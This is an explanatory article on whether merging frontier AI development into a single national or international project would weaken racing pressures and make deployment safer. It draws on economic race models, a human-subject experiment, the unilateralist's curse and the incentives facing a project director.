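# How Centralizing AI Development Changes the Incentives to Deploy Safely

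## What it means for AI development to be centralized

Centralizing AI development means reducing the number of projects that develop frontier models to one, within a country or worldwide. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. Several companies currently train them and compete for customers, investors and staff. A company that expects a rival to launch a similar model next month has a reason to cut its safety testing short. Doing so would be racing, which means developing or deploying faster than one otherwise would because a rival might get there first.

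One proposal for reducing the pressure to deploy early is to have a single project train all the frontier models, so that its managers can take longer over testing without falling behind a rival. However, rivals also help expose flaws in each other's models, because their engineers know enough to recognize the flaws and their companies gain when the flaws become public. A project without rivals loses that scrutiny, and it may still have its own reasons to deploy too soon, such as revenue, a political deadline or a competitor abroad.

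Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these effects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people at all cognitive work. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between western developers, though perhaps not by much, because regulation could also restrain separate companies and teams inside one project can race each other. They also expect that fewer people would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. They find the overall effect very unclear but lean against centralization, mainly because it would concentrate power in a few hands.

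### Definition and scope

Hadshar and Davidson count AI development as centralized if only one project does pre-training. Pre-training is the first large stage of building a model, in which the model learns general abilities from a very large body of text and other data. Developers then adjust, or fine-tune, the model for particular uses with smaller amounts of data. The test therefore concerns who can make a new frontier model, not who sells or supervises it.

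Strictly regulating several developers does not centralize development in this sense. If five companies train frontier models and a regulator can halt any of their training runs, development in that country is tightly controlled, but five organizations still have the skills to build and judge a frontier model. If instead one project does all the pre-training and twenty companies fine-tune its models and sell access to them, development is centralized, even though customers can choose among many sellers. Forethought thinks versions of both arrangements are worth exploring, and that the difference between a good and a bad version of either one matters more than the number of projects.

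Centralization can also be national or worldwide. A single American project would have no domestic rivals but would still compete with developers in China. Only worldwide centralization would leave a project with no rivals.

Government ownership is also distinct from centralization. A state could own half of every AI company and still let them compete, or it could grant a monopoly to a private company in which it owns no stake.

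### Three routes to a single project

One company could buy the others or pull so far ahead that they give up. Training costs might rise until the market supports only one developer. A company might also use its models to automate AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next and the company's lead keeps growing. At the extreme, the company would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all others.

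Forethought doubts that rising costs alone would leave only one developer. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both cover their costs. Suppose training costs $50 billion. In a market worth $120 billion, two equal developers take in $60 billion each, and both can stay. In a market worth $80 billion, they take in only $40 billion each, and one has to leave. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. Governments could limit a developer that is far ahead by requiring it to sell cheap access to its models, or to sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

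On this route, a chief executive still decides whether to deploy, subject to whatever control the board and investors exercise. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of frontier companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A launch can kill people within half an hour, while the harm from releasing a model comes later, when people misuse it at scale. But in both cases one person makes a decision that could affect millions of people.

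A government could also merge the companies or take them over by buying them, seizing them, or moving their staff and chips into a national project. A president, a department head or a board that they appoint would then make the deployment decision. The same government could end up as developer, main customer and regulator. Forethought expects ties between the state and AI developers to be close in any case, but closer with a single project, because there is only one president, whose attention is limited. A government can also be heavily involved while the companies stay separate, through defense contracts and public-private partnerships that can serve many of the same purposes as a merger.

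The remaining route is a joint monopoly of states. Governments would agree by treaty that only one international organization may train frontier models, and would close or absorb their national developers. A council of member states would decide on deployment. If it required unanimity, one cautious member could hold up a release, whereas majority voting would let the others override that member. Of the three routes, this is the only one that aims to remove foreign rivals, and it would work only if every state able to train a frontier model joined and none trained one in secret.

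### What counts as deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, inside or outside the developer's organization. The decision to deploy has several stages, and a developer can be careful at one and careless at another.

A developer's staff usually use a model before customers do, to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. Customers do not see the decision to start using it internally, and may not know that the model exists.

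In a limited release, only selected outsiders get access to a model. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how partners in a program called Project Glasswing used it to find and fix flaws before the model's public release. Even a restricted release can have large effects. In June 2026, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the pre-Mythos monthly record.

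General release opens the model to anyone who pays, or to everyone if the developer publishes the weights. The developer can later withdraw a paid service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The developer may also transfer a model to a military or another government agency, possibly with fewer restrictions than the public version. In a government-run project, such a transfer might require only an instruction from one office to another.

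These stages can happen in a different order, and centralization could change which of them matter most. Competing companies have to sell good models to keep their customers. A single project would not have to, and Forethought points out that it could keep its most advanced systems to itself. The most consequential decisions might then be about internal use and transfers to agencies, which are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

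### Perverse incentives, leads and outside checks

A perverse incentive is a reward that leads someone to act against the purpose of the arrangement that offers it. A call center might pay its agents for each completed call in order to help more customers, but the agents earn more if they hang up on anyone with a difficult problem. Similarly, a government might found a single AI project to develop AI carefully, but then renew the director's budget for impressive launches.

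A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leading developer's present capability. If the only bakery in a town has a competitor that needs six months to open, its owner can close for two weeks to repair a faulty oven and still reopen as the only baker. If the competitor opens next Monday, the owner would lose customers by closing and may be tempted to keep baking. A lead similarly gives an AI developer time to pause. Forethought concludes that a country that speeds up now may race less later, because it can use the longer lead for safety work once AI reaches human level. That works only if the leader is willing to pause. Pausing may be politically difficult for a project whose founders promised to beat China, however far ahead it is.

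An outside check is a person or body independent of the developer that can discover or publicize a safety problem, or can block or punish a deployment. In the restaurant business, a health inspector who can close a kitchen and a food critic who can only publish are both outside checks. The head chef is not one, however conscientious, because the owner can fire the chef. For an AI developer, outside checks may include regulators, courts, journalists, independent testers and rival companies.

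### How concentrated frontier development is in late 2026

No country has centralized frontier development, and by some measures the field has become more crowded. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Most of these are not at the frontier, but the number of developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price also rose, from 2 to 8 over about three years. A developer typically stays in that group for a few months.

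*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of companies in China produce competitive models.

The leading developers' best models also have similar ratings. Stanford HAI (2026) reported ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 points, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of *d* points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's model about 53% of the time. They would prefer it about 61% of the time over the model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which scored 1,424.

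Rankings also depend on the task. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did poorly at software engineering.

Top AI models now hold their lead for less time. OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language models, for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the index, the next-longest stay in first place was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reports that the top-ranked model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. These figures describe individual models, so they are only a rough guide to a company's lead. A model can lose first place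 to a newer one from the same company, and a developer may have a stronger model in internal use or limited release.

The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The newest model in that comparison dates from December 2025. If the American companies had merged during that period, their nearest rival would have been months behind instead of weeks. Models with published weights are closer. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed the best closed models by four months since January 2026.

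The markets that supply AI developers are much more concentrated. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for AI chips (graphics processing units) in 2023, and three companies had 74% of the cloud computing market. The OECD warns that such bottlenecks could gradually reduce competition among model developers too.

### Proposals for and against government control

The call for an American national project came from advocates of faster AI development. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024). The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and a top defense priority rating for the supplies involved. Its stated aim was to win a race with China. Because the contracts could go to many companies,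 the program would not necessarily centralize AI development.

The 2026 proposals mostly concern ownership. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A seven-member commission would vote those shares to block decisions that harm the public, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies would remain separate, so this is not centralization, although one shareholder would have a large say in all of them. The commission would have mixed incentives because it would also manage a fund that pays every American a dividend, and blocking a lucrative release could reduce the fund's value.

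Proposals for government ownership of AI companies differ in how much the government would take. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the government to seize the companies without compensation under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). President Trump spoke favorably of a "partnership" with the companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*), but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that several of them signed in September is voluntary.

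Opponents object on legal and economic grounds. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that taking half of a company's stock violates the US Constitution's Takings Clause, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Adam Thierer, makes a broader case against both "hard" nationalization (outright ownership) and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit sharing. Thierer argues that under either, officials would choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, whereas competition would test many approaches at once. Thierer prefers broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations. The argument is mainly about innovation, but it also applies to safety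 methods. If officials back the wrong method, a single project may have no competitor whose results would reveal the mistake.

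## Why fewer competing developers could mean slower, safer development

A developer that spends an extra month on testing bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. The developer loses more from the delay when it has rivals. The strongest case for centralization builds on this reasoning, and researchers have used several economic models to work out how much the number of developers matters. According to two other arguments, based on probability, more developers also mean more opportunities for a serious mistake, even if none of them cares about winning.

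### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model in which *n* teams race to build the first highly advanced AI. Each team's capability *c*, which represents its talent and resources, is a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Because precautions take time, a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

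In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the model, gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a firm regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it regards the two as equally bad, so a team that expects to lose gains nothing by preventing a disaster.

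Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. The strongest team wins, but it cannot take every precaution it would like, because the runner-up could then skimp on its own and overtake. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the two. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up has to go just below *s* − Δ to win, and a win at that level is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is secure as long as staying behind is worth at least as much as overtaking:

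(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The winner therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the winner's safety level is 0.6. The runner-up could win only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3, the same as staying behind.

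More teams make this worse because the top two are usually closer in capability when there are more competitors. If capabilities are random, the average gap between the top two teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), and the average risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), as long as *μ* is no larger than *e*. If *μ* and *e* both equal 1, the risk is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 83% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The reduction also adds ε to the risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at complete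 safety, which leaves a disaster risk of 1 − *μ*/(*en*). With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. A team in a large field has less reason to fear that reducing safety will make it cause a disaster, because it will probably lose.

Neither formula covers a lone team. It is certain to win whatever it does, so it gains nothing by going below complete safety.

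Fewer teams are safer, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take big risks while strong ones can be careful. Adding teams makes each of them less careful, but it also makes it less likely that a weak team will win. At an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 72%. If *μ* is 5, so that capability matters much more than skipping precautions, the same change lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. The case for merging is therefore strongest when a developer can gain a lot of time by skipping precautions.

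Lowering the enmity between teams also reduces risk in this model, even without merging them. When capabilities are public and *μ* is no larger than *e*, the risk depends on the product *e*(*n* + 1), so halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk as much as reducing them to two. Bova and colleagues propose lowering enmity by having developers pledge part of any extremely large profits to good causes, which would leave them less to compete for. If every developer pledged half the prize, and valued the donations as highly as its own profits, enmity would in effect halve.

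### Racing at an expected loss

AI developers compete for the same chips and researchers, so a new company may only spread these more thinly, whereas in the 2013 model each new team brings its own capability to the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model an industry where firms share a fixed pool of resources and each divides its portion between speed and safety. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down, which lowers its chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms share the pool, a larger part of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

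The model also has a critical number of firms, below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. With more firms than that, the expected value of success is negative because the risk of catastrophe outweighs the prize, but the firms keep racing. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

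Suppose a firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe and gain 60 by winning the race. If the firm stays out, its rivals still race and the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so it expects to lose 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 33%, but the firm also has a one in four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, which is worth about 10. Its expected loss is then about 23. Each firm does better by joining, although all of them would be better off if nobody raced.

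Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to states. In its model, they deploy AI early, although the usual theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that they would wait before deploying something so unpredictable. Each state would suffer the same ruin if a rival deployed first, so the danger is no longer a reason to wait.

This helps explain why the heads of AI companies can call for regulation while investing billions in faster development. They may sincerely want everyone to slow down but see no point in slowing down alone.

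In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on catastrophe risk depends on how many firms are competing. Below the critical number of firms, extra resources can make development safer because each firm has more to spend on safety as well as speed, while above it they make the race more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A well-funded single project would fit that advice.

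Even so, having fewer developers improves welfare in only some of the model's environments. A government project designed to put safety first could reduce the risk by joining the race, since private firms might respond by becoming more cautious. A firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can also slow down the others.

### The price of one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives how much safer a month of delay would have to make the world before a developer accepted it, which depends on the number of developers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of *N* developers chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research,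 and the rest goes to serving customers.

A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a commercial prize, Π.

Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. With Gan's numbers, a one-year delay cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. But delay also means that people spend longer living with models that are already dangerous. Cumulative hazard, *H*, adds up the risk over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. The value of a month, *V*, is the net amount by which one more month of delay by every developer lowers *H*.

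The delay hurdle is how much cumulative hazard must fall for a developer to accept another month of delay. It has three parts.

The first part is impatience. If a developer without rivals waits a month, it receives all its future earnings a month later, which reduces their value by the monthly discount rate, *r*. It therefore accepts the delay if *V* is at least *r*. Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, or 3% a year.

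The second part is the hazard externality, the risk a developer's speed imposes on others, which the developer does not count. With *N* equal developers, each one's models produce 1/*N* of the hazard, so a developer that slows down alone lowers the total by only *V*/*N*. The other developers benefit too, but the one that slows down weighs only its own benefit against its own cost. It waits if *V*/*N* is at least *r*, so *V* has to reach *Nr*, which is (*N* − 1)*r* more than it would need to be without the externality.

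The third part is the contest for the prize. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against any one rival by e^*κ*, where *κ* measures how much being early matters. Gan's value is 7.5% a month, which means that a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. When *N* developers are level, each has a 1/*N* chance of winning, and a month's delay by one of them reduces its chance by *κ*(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). Multiplying by the prize, Π, gives the expected loss. Dividing by what the developer can expect to own, Π/*N* + *B*, expresses that loss as a fraction of its stake:

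*κ*(*N* − 1)Π / [*N*(Π + *NB*)]

The developer accepts the month if *V*/*N* is at least *r* plus this fraction. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the full hurdle:

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)Π/(Π + *NB*)

Gan assumes the prize is three times as large as the remaining business (Π = 3*B*), so Π/(Π + *NB*) becomes 3/(3 + *N*). For two developers, the hurdle is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5, or 5.0% a month. The table lists each hurdle in percent a month and the resulting probability of catastrophe.

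| Developers | Impatience | Hazard externality | Contest | Delay hurdle | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 81% |

Three competing developers would refuse a month's delay even if it cut the cumulative hazard by 8%, while a sole developer would accept a month's delay that cut it by only 0.25%. The takeoff period lasts 18 months with three developers, 28 months with two, and 69 months with one.

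Most of the benefit comes from the last merger. Going from three developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, and going from two to one lowers it by another 47. A developer with even one rival can still lose the prize by waiting. A national project with a strong foreign competitor would therefore be closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

Gan derives the 6% for several developers under a limit that binds them all at once. Because everyone slows down together, no developer gains an advantage by being early, and their joint decision is the same as a sole owner's. In this model, a government could get the full safety benefit of centralization without merging any companies, if it could enforce the limit. Reducing the reward for speed would achieve most of that benefit. With three separate developers and a prize that does not depend on arrival dates,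 the chance of catastrophe is 12%.

One developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three. If one developer slows to the pace set by that rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from the rule. Small acts of restraint may not slow the rivals, and can make them speed up when the prize is small. Gan is therefore less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about the influence of a single cautious firm.

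### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the calibration as illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set *κ* at the level that makes three racing developers spend half their computing power on research. These choices are part of the reason the contest outweighs the hurdle, and nobody has measured how much a month's lead is worth in the AI market. Halving *κ* lowers the risk with three developers from 75% to 49%.

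The chance that full-speed development ends in catastrophe matters even more. If it is 25%, the hurdle for three developers is 1.7% a month, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule, but the rule now reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 21 percentage points, from 25% to about 4%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. When the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality alone lead the three developers to spend more than half their computing power on research, so no value of *κ* leads them to spend exactly half.

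The result also depends on whether delay makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months, a slower takeoff would only prolong exposure to dangerous models. *V* would be negative, and even a sole developer would have no reason to slow down. If safety research depends mostly on access to more advanced models, centralization would therefore help less than Gan's table suggests.

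These doubts don't change the direction of the effect. Under Gan's main assumptions, adding a developer raises the hurdle whatever the values of *r*, *κ*, Π and *B*. How much safety a merger would add remains uncertain.

### An experiment with human players

These models assume that developers calculate their best move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) used an online game to study how people behave. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other participant. The analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

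In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

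Players chose unsafe development about 58% of the time. Even in the 90% group, where a player who always chose it and won would almost certainly lose everything, players chose it 56% of the time.

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of whether a player chose unsafe development. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a player who had just been safe would switch to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also took more risks. After a round in which both had been safe, each additional step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafe development by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048).

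The finding about lagging players is fragile. When Fernández Domingos and Han excluded each player's first choice from the analysis, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates instead suggest that those further ahead took more risks. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate measure of players' appetite for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held, and they found the effects of rivals and race position only when they explored the data afterwards.

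The experiment is also limited as evidence about centralization because every participant had exactly one rival, so it did not test how much more safely people would act with none. Participants did respond to a competitor's carelessness, but the game rewarded haste heavily. Two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. The results therefore give modest support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals.

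### Repeated chances of failure

Having more developers could also be more dangerous even if none of them were in a hurry. Suppose five developers each build a very advanced AI, each has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. The chance that all five avoid a catastrophe is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, which leaves a 22.6% chance of at least one. A single project in their place would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below 22.6%, so it could be four times as dangerous as each of the five and still be slightly safer than all five together.

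Gan examines a similar possibility. In the main version of the model, the total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. In another version, each developer's AI models carry a fixed hazard of their own. Competitive pressure then peaks at three developers, so adding a fourth can slow each of them a little. Total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five, because there are more AI models that could go wrong.

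The 22.6% figure is based on the developers failing independently, which is unlikely to be completely true. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train similar kinds of models. If all five would overlook the same flaw, they would all fail or all succeed, and their combined risk would be only 5%. A single project would then be safer only if its own risk were below 5%. The true threshold probably lies between 5% and 22.6%.

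The total risk also depends on how many risky models are built, and a single project may build many. If it trained five in succession, each with an independent 5% risk, the total risk would again be 22.6%. A merger lowers the total only if the project builds fewer risky models than the separate companies would have built combined, or if it learns enough from each model to make the next one safer.

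The calculation also assumes that one failure is decisive, whatever the other developers achieve. That makes sense if a dangerous AI could do irreversible harm before anyone could respond. If there were time to respond, another developer's safe AI might help contain it. Having several developers also means more attempts to solve the underlying safety problem. If each of five developers had an independent 20% chance of finding a reliable method, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would find it. That would help everyone only if the successful developer shared the method, or showed that it was affordable, before another developer failed. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such discoveries to themselves.

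### The most optimistic developer decides

A related problem arises when several developers have to make the same judgment. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, but they can misjudge whether the action would do good. A harmful action will still happen if one member overestimates its benefits enough. In 1859, for example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

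AI developers could be in the same position if several had similar models and each was deciding whether to publish the weights. If four decided against it but a fifth went ahead, anyone could download a model with those abilities, and the other four's caution would have achieved little.

If each member has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one of *N* members approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the action has a true value of −1, and each member's estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One member acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one member goes ahead is about 50% with four members and 58% with five.

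Unlike the race models, this argument does not depend on greed or rivalry. The members are not competing for anything, so reducing the commercial prize would not help. A single project would help because only one organization could then make the mistake.

Careful developers could also adjust for the problem without merging. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg calculate that two members should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four members only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues for such adjustments in more detail. A member's decision matters only when all the others have held back, so a member inclined to act should consider what the others might have noticed. In one of its examples, with 15 members whose impressions are right 75% of the time, a member with a favorable impression should act on it only about 15% of the time.

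Some firms do reason like this. The same essay cites a study of federal auctions in which bidders allowed for the risk that the winner had overestimated the value of the prize. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg doubt that people can usually do such calculations. AI developers would have a further reason not to hold back, because they would lose revenue and market share to a less cautious rival.

A majority vote would work better than either approach. If five members with independent errors voted on the action in the example, they would wrongly approve it only about 3% of the time, compared with 16% for a single member and 58% for five members acting separately. This supports making release decisions jointly, which doesn't require putting one organization in charge. Five companies that needed the group's majority approval for each release could outperform a merged company in which one chief executive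 decided. An international project might get the same benefit from majority voting among its member states. Under a unanimity rule, the curse would work in reverse, and single members would block too many beneficial releases.

### What happens to the sole developer's judgment

All these arguments compare a group of developers with one equally competent developer. The lone team in the 2013 model knows exactly how safe its AI is. Gan's sole developer knows how much hazard a month of delay would remove, and the formula describes only how it would act on that knowledge. Neither model allows for the possibility that developers learn about their own mistakes partly from their rivals.

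The result depends on the developer knowing how much a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose one more month of testing would actually lower the cumulative hazard by 2%. A sole developer with a hurdle of 0.25% should accept the delay. But if its managers believe their tests have already found nearly everything and estimate the benefit at only 0.1%, they will release the model now, even without a rival.

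The models also treat the sole developer as a single person with consistent aims. A real project would have a director, funders and competing departments, and its teams could race each other for promotion or computing power, as Forethought pointed out. The developer in these models also considers only its own losses from a catastrophe, which leaves out most of the harm to the public.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognize a version of the problem in a rule that lets the tallest member of a group decide for everyone. The rule removes the curse but offers no protection if that member has poor judgment. In their example, one unbiased member approves the harmful action 16% of the time. If the absence of critics led that member to overrate every proposal by an average of one unit, the member would approve the harmful action 50% of the time, about as often as at least one of four unbiased members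 would if each acted alone.

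## Why a developer with no domestic rival may still release too early

A developer without rivals still has reasons to hurry. Delay costs the project money, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders. Its leaders may also face an election or a budget review. Economists who study monopolies disagree about the net effect of these pressures, because a company without competitors is also freer to wait, and may even wait too long.

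### Harm to people outside the project

The hurdle for Gan's sole developer is the monthly discount rate *r* of 0.25%. It reflects only the developer's own losses, but everyone else's are easy to add.

Let *b* be the present value of the project's own stake, which a catastrophe would destroy, and let *W* be the value that outsiders place on survival. A month's delay costs the project *rb*. If the delay lowers the hazard by *V*, the project gains *Vb* and outsiders gain *VW*. The project ignores the second gain and accepts the delay if *V* is at least *r*. For society as a whole, the delay is worthwhile if *V*(*b* + *W*) is at least *rb*, or:

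*V* ≥ *r* · *b*/(*b* + *W*)

Suppose outsiders have nine times as much at stake as the project (*W* = 9*b*). Society's hurdle is then 0.025% a month, a tenth of the project's. If the project is worth $1 trillion, a month's delay costs it $2.5 billion. If that delay cut the hazard by 0.1%, it would be worth about $1 billion to the project and $9 billion to everyone else. The project would refuse to delay, even though the total benefit is four times the cost. Nobody has measured *W*, and it could be far more than nine times *b*.

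The gap between society's hurdle and the project's narrows if the public also loses from delay, as patients would if AI led to new medical treatments. Suppose that 6*b* of the outsiders' 9*b* is benefits from AI itself. Society then loses 7*rb* from a month's delay, and its hurdle rises to 0.175%. This is still below the project's hurdle, and would remain so unless outsiders were more impatient than the project. Some of them might be, such as people who are seriously ill.

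Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates what customers would give up if a single lab put safety first. Under this plan, the lab does only safety research for a period, then develops its AI at the original pace. One version lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the value of five years of service, because most of that value comes later. If safety research is as productive as Gan's main scenario assumes, the smallest loss in any version is 4.1%. Gan does not convert lost services and lower risk into a common unit, so readers have to decide whether the trade is worthwhile.

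How much customers lose from a delay also depends on whether they can use the lab's development hardware once the work is finished. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that half the lab's computing power goes to making its models more capable. If customers could use all of that power as soon as the work was finished, finishing a month earlier would be worth a lot to them, but they would lose much less by waiting if the hardware were poorly suited to serving them.

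In Gan's scenario, managers who focus on the short term are a larger danger than a developer that ignores outsiders. A sole developer that considers only its own stake still lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%, so considering outsiders too could lower it by at most six more percentage points. But the 6% assumes that the decision-maker cares about the project's entire future, and the project's managers may care more about the next few years.

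### Personal and political rewards for speed

A director may leave long before the project earns most of its money. Suppose the director has a 2.5% chance each month of losing the job, which means an average of 40 months in office, and gets credit for a model only if it launches before the director leaves. Each month of delay then lowers the launch's expected value to the director by 0.25% for impatience plus 2.5% for the chance of missing the launch, so the director's hurdle is 2.75% a month, 11 times the project's. Gan derives the same hurdle for competing developers that each count all the hazard from their own research, and finds a 33% chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, a director with an ordinary career could raise the risk from 6% to 33% even with no competitors. The length of the director's term is an assumption, but even a director who isn't reckless would have this incentive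 if the reward depended on still being in office at launch.

Political deadlines work in a similar way. If a government runs the project and faces an election in November, a launch in October helps the current leaders, while a launch in December may help their opponents. The leaders get the credit immediately, but an accident might not happen until they have left office, and the public would bear most of the harm. Forethought warns that a project founded to beat China would find it hard to pause, but this is a prediction. Older state programs that faced schedule pressure, such as NASA's, provide better evidence about deadlines.

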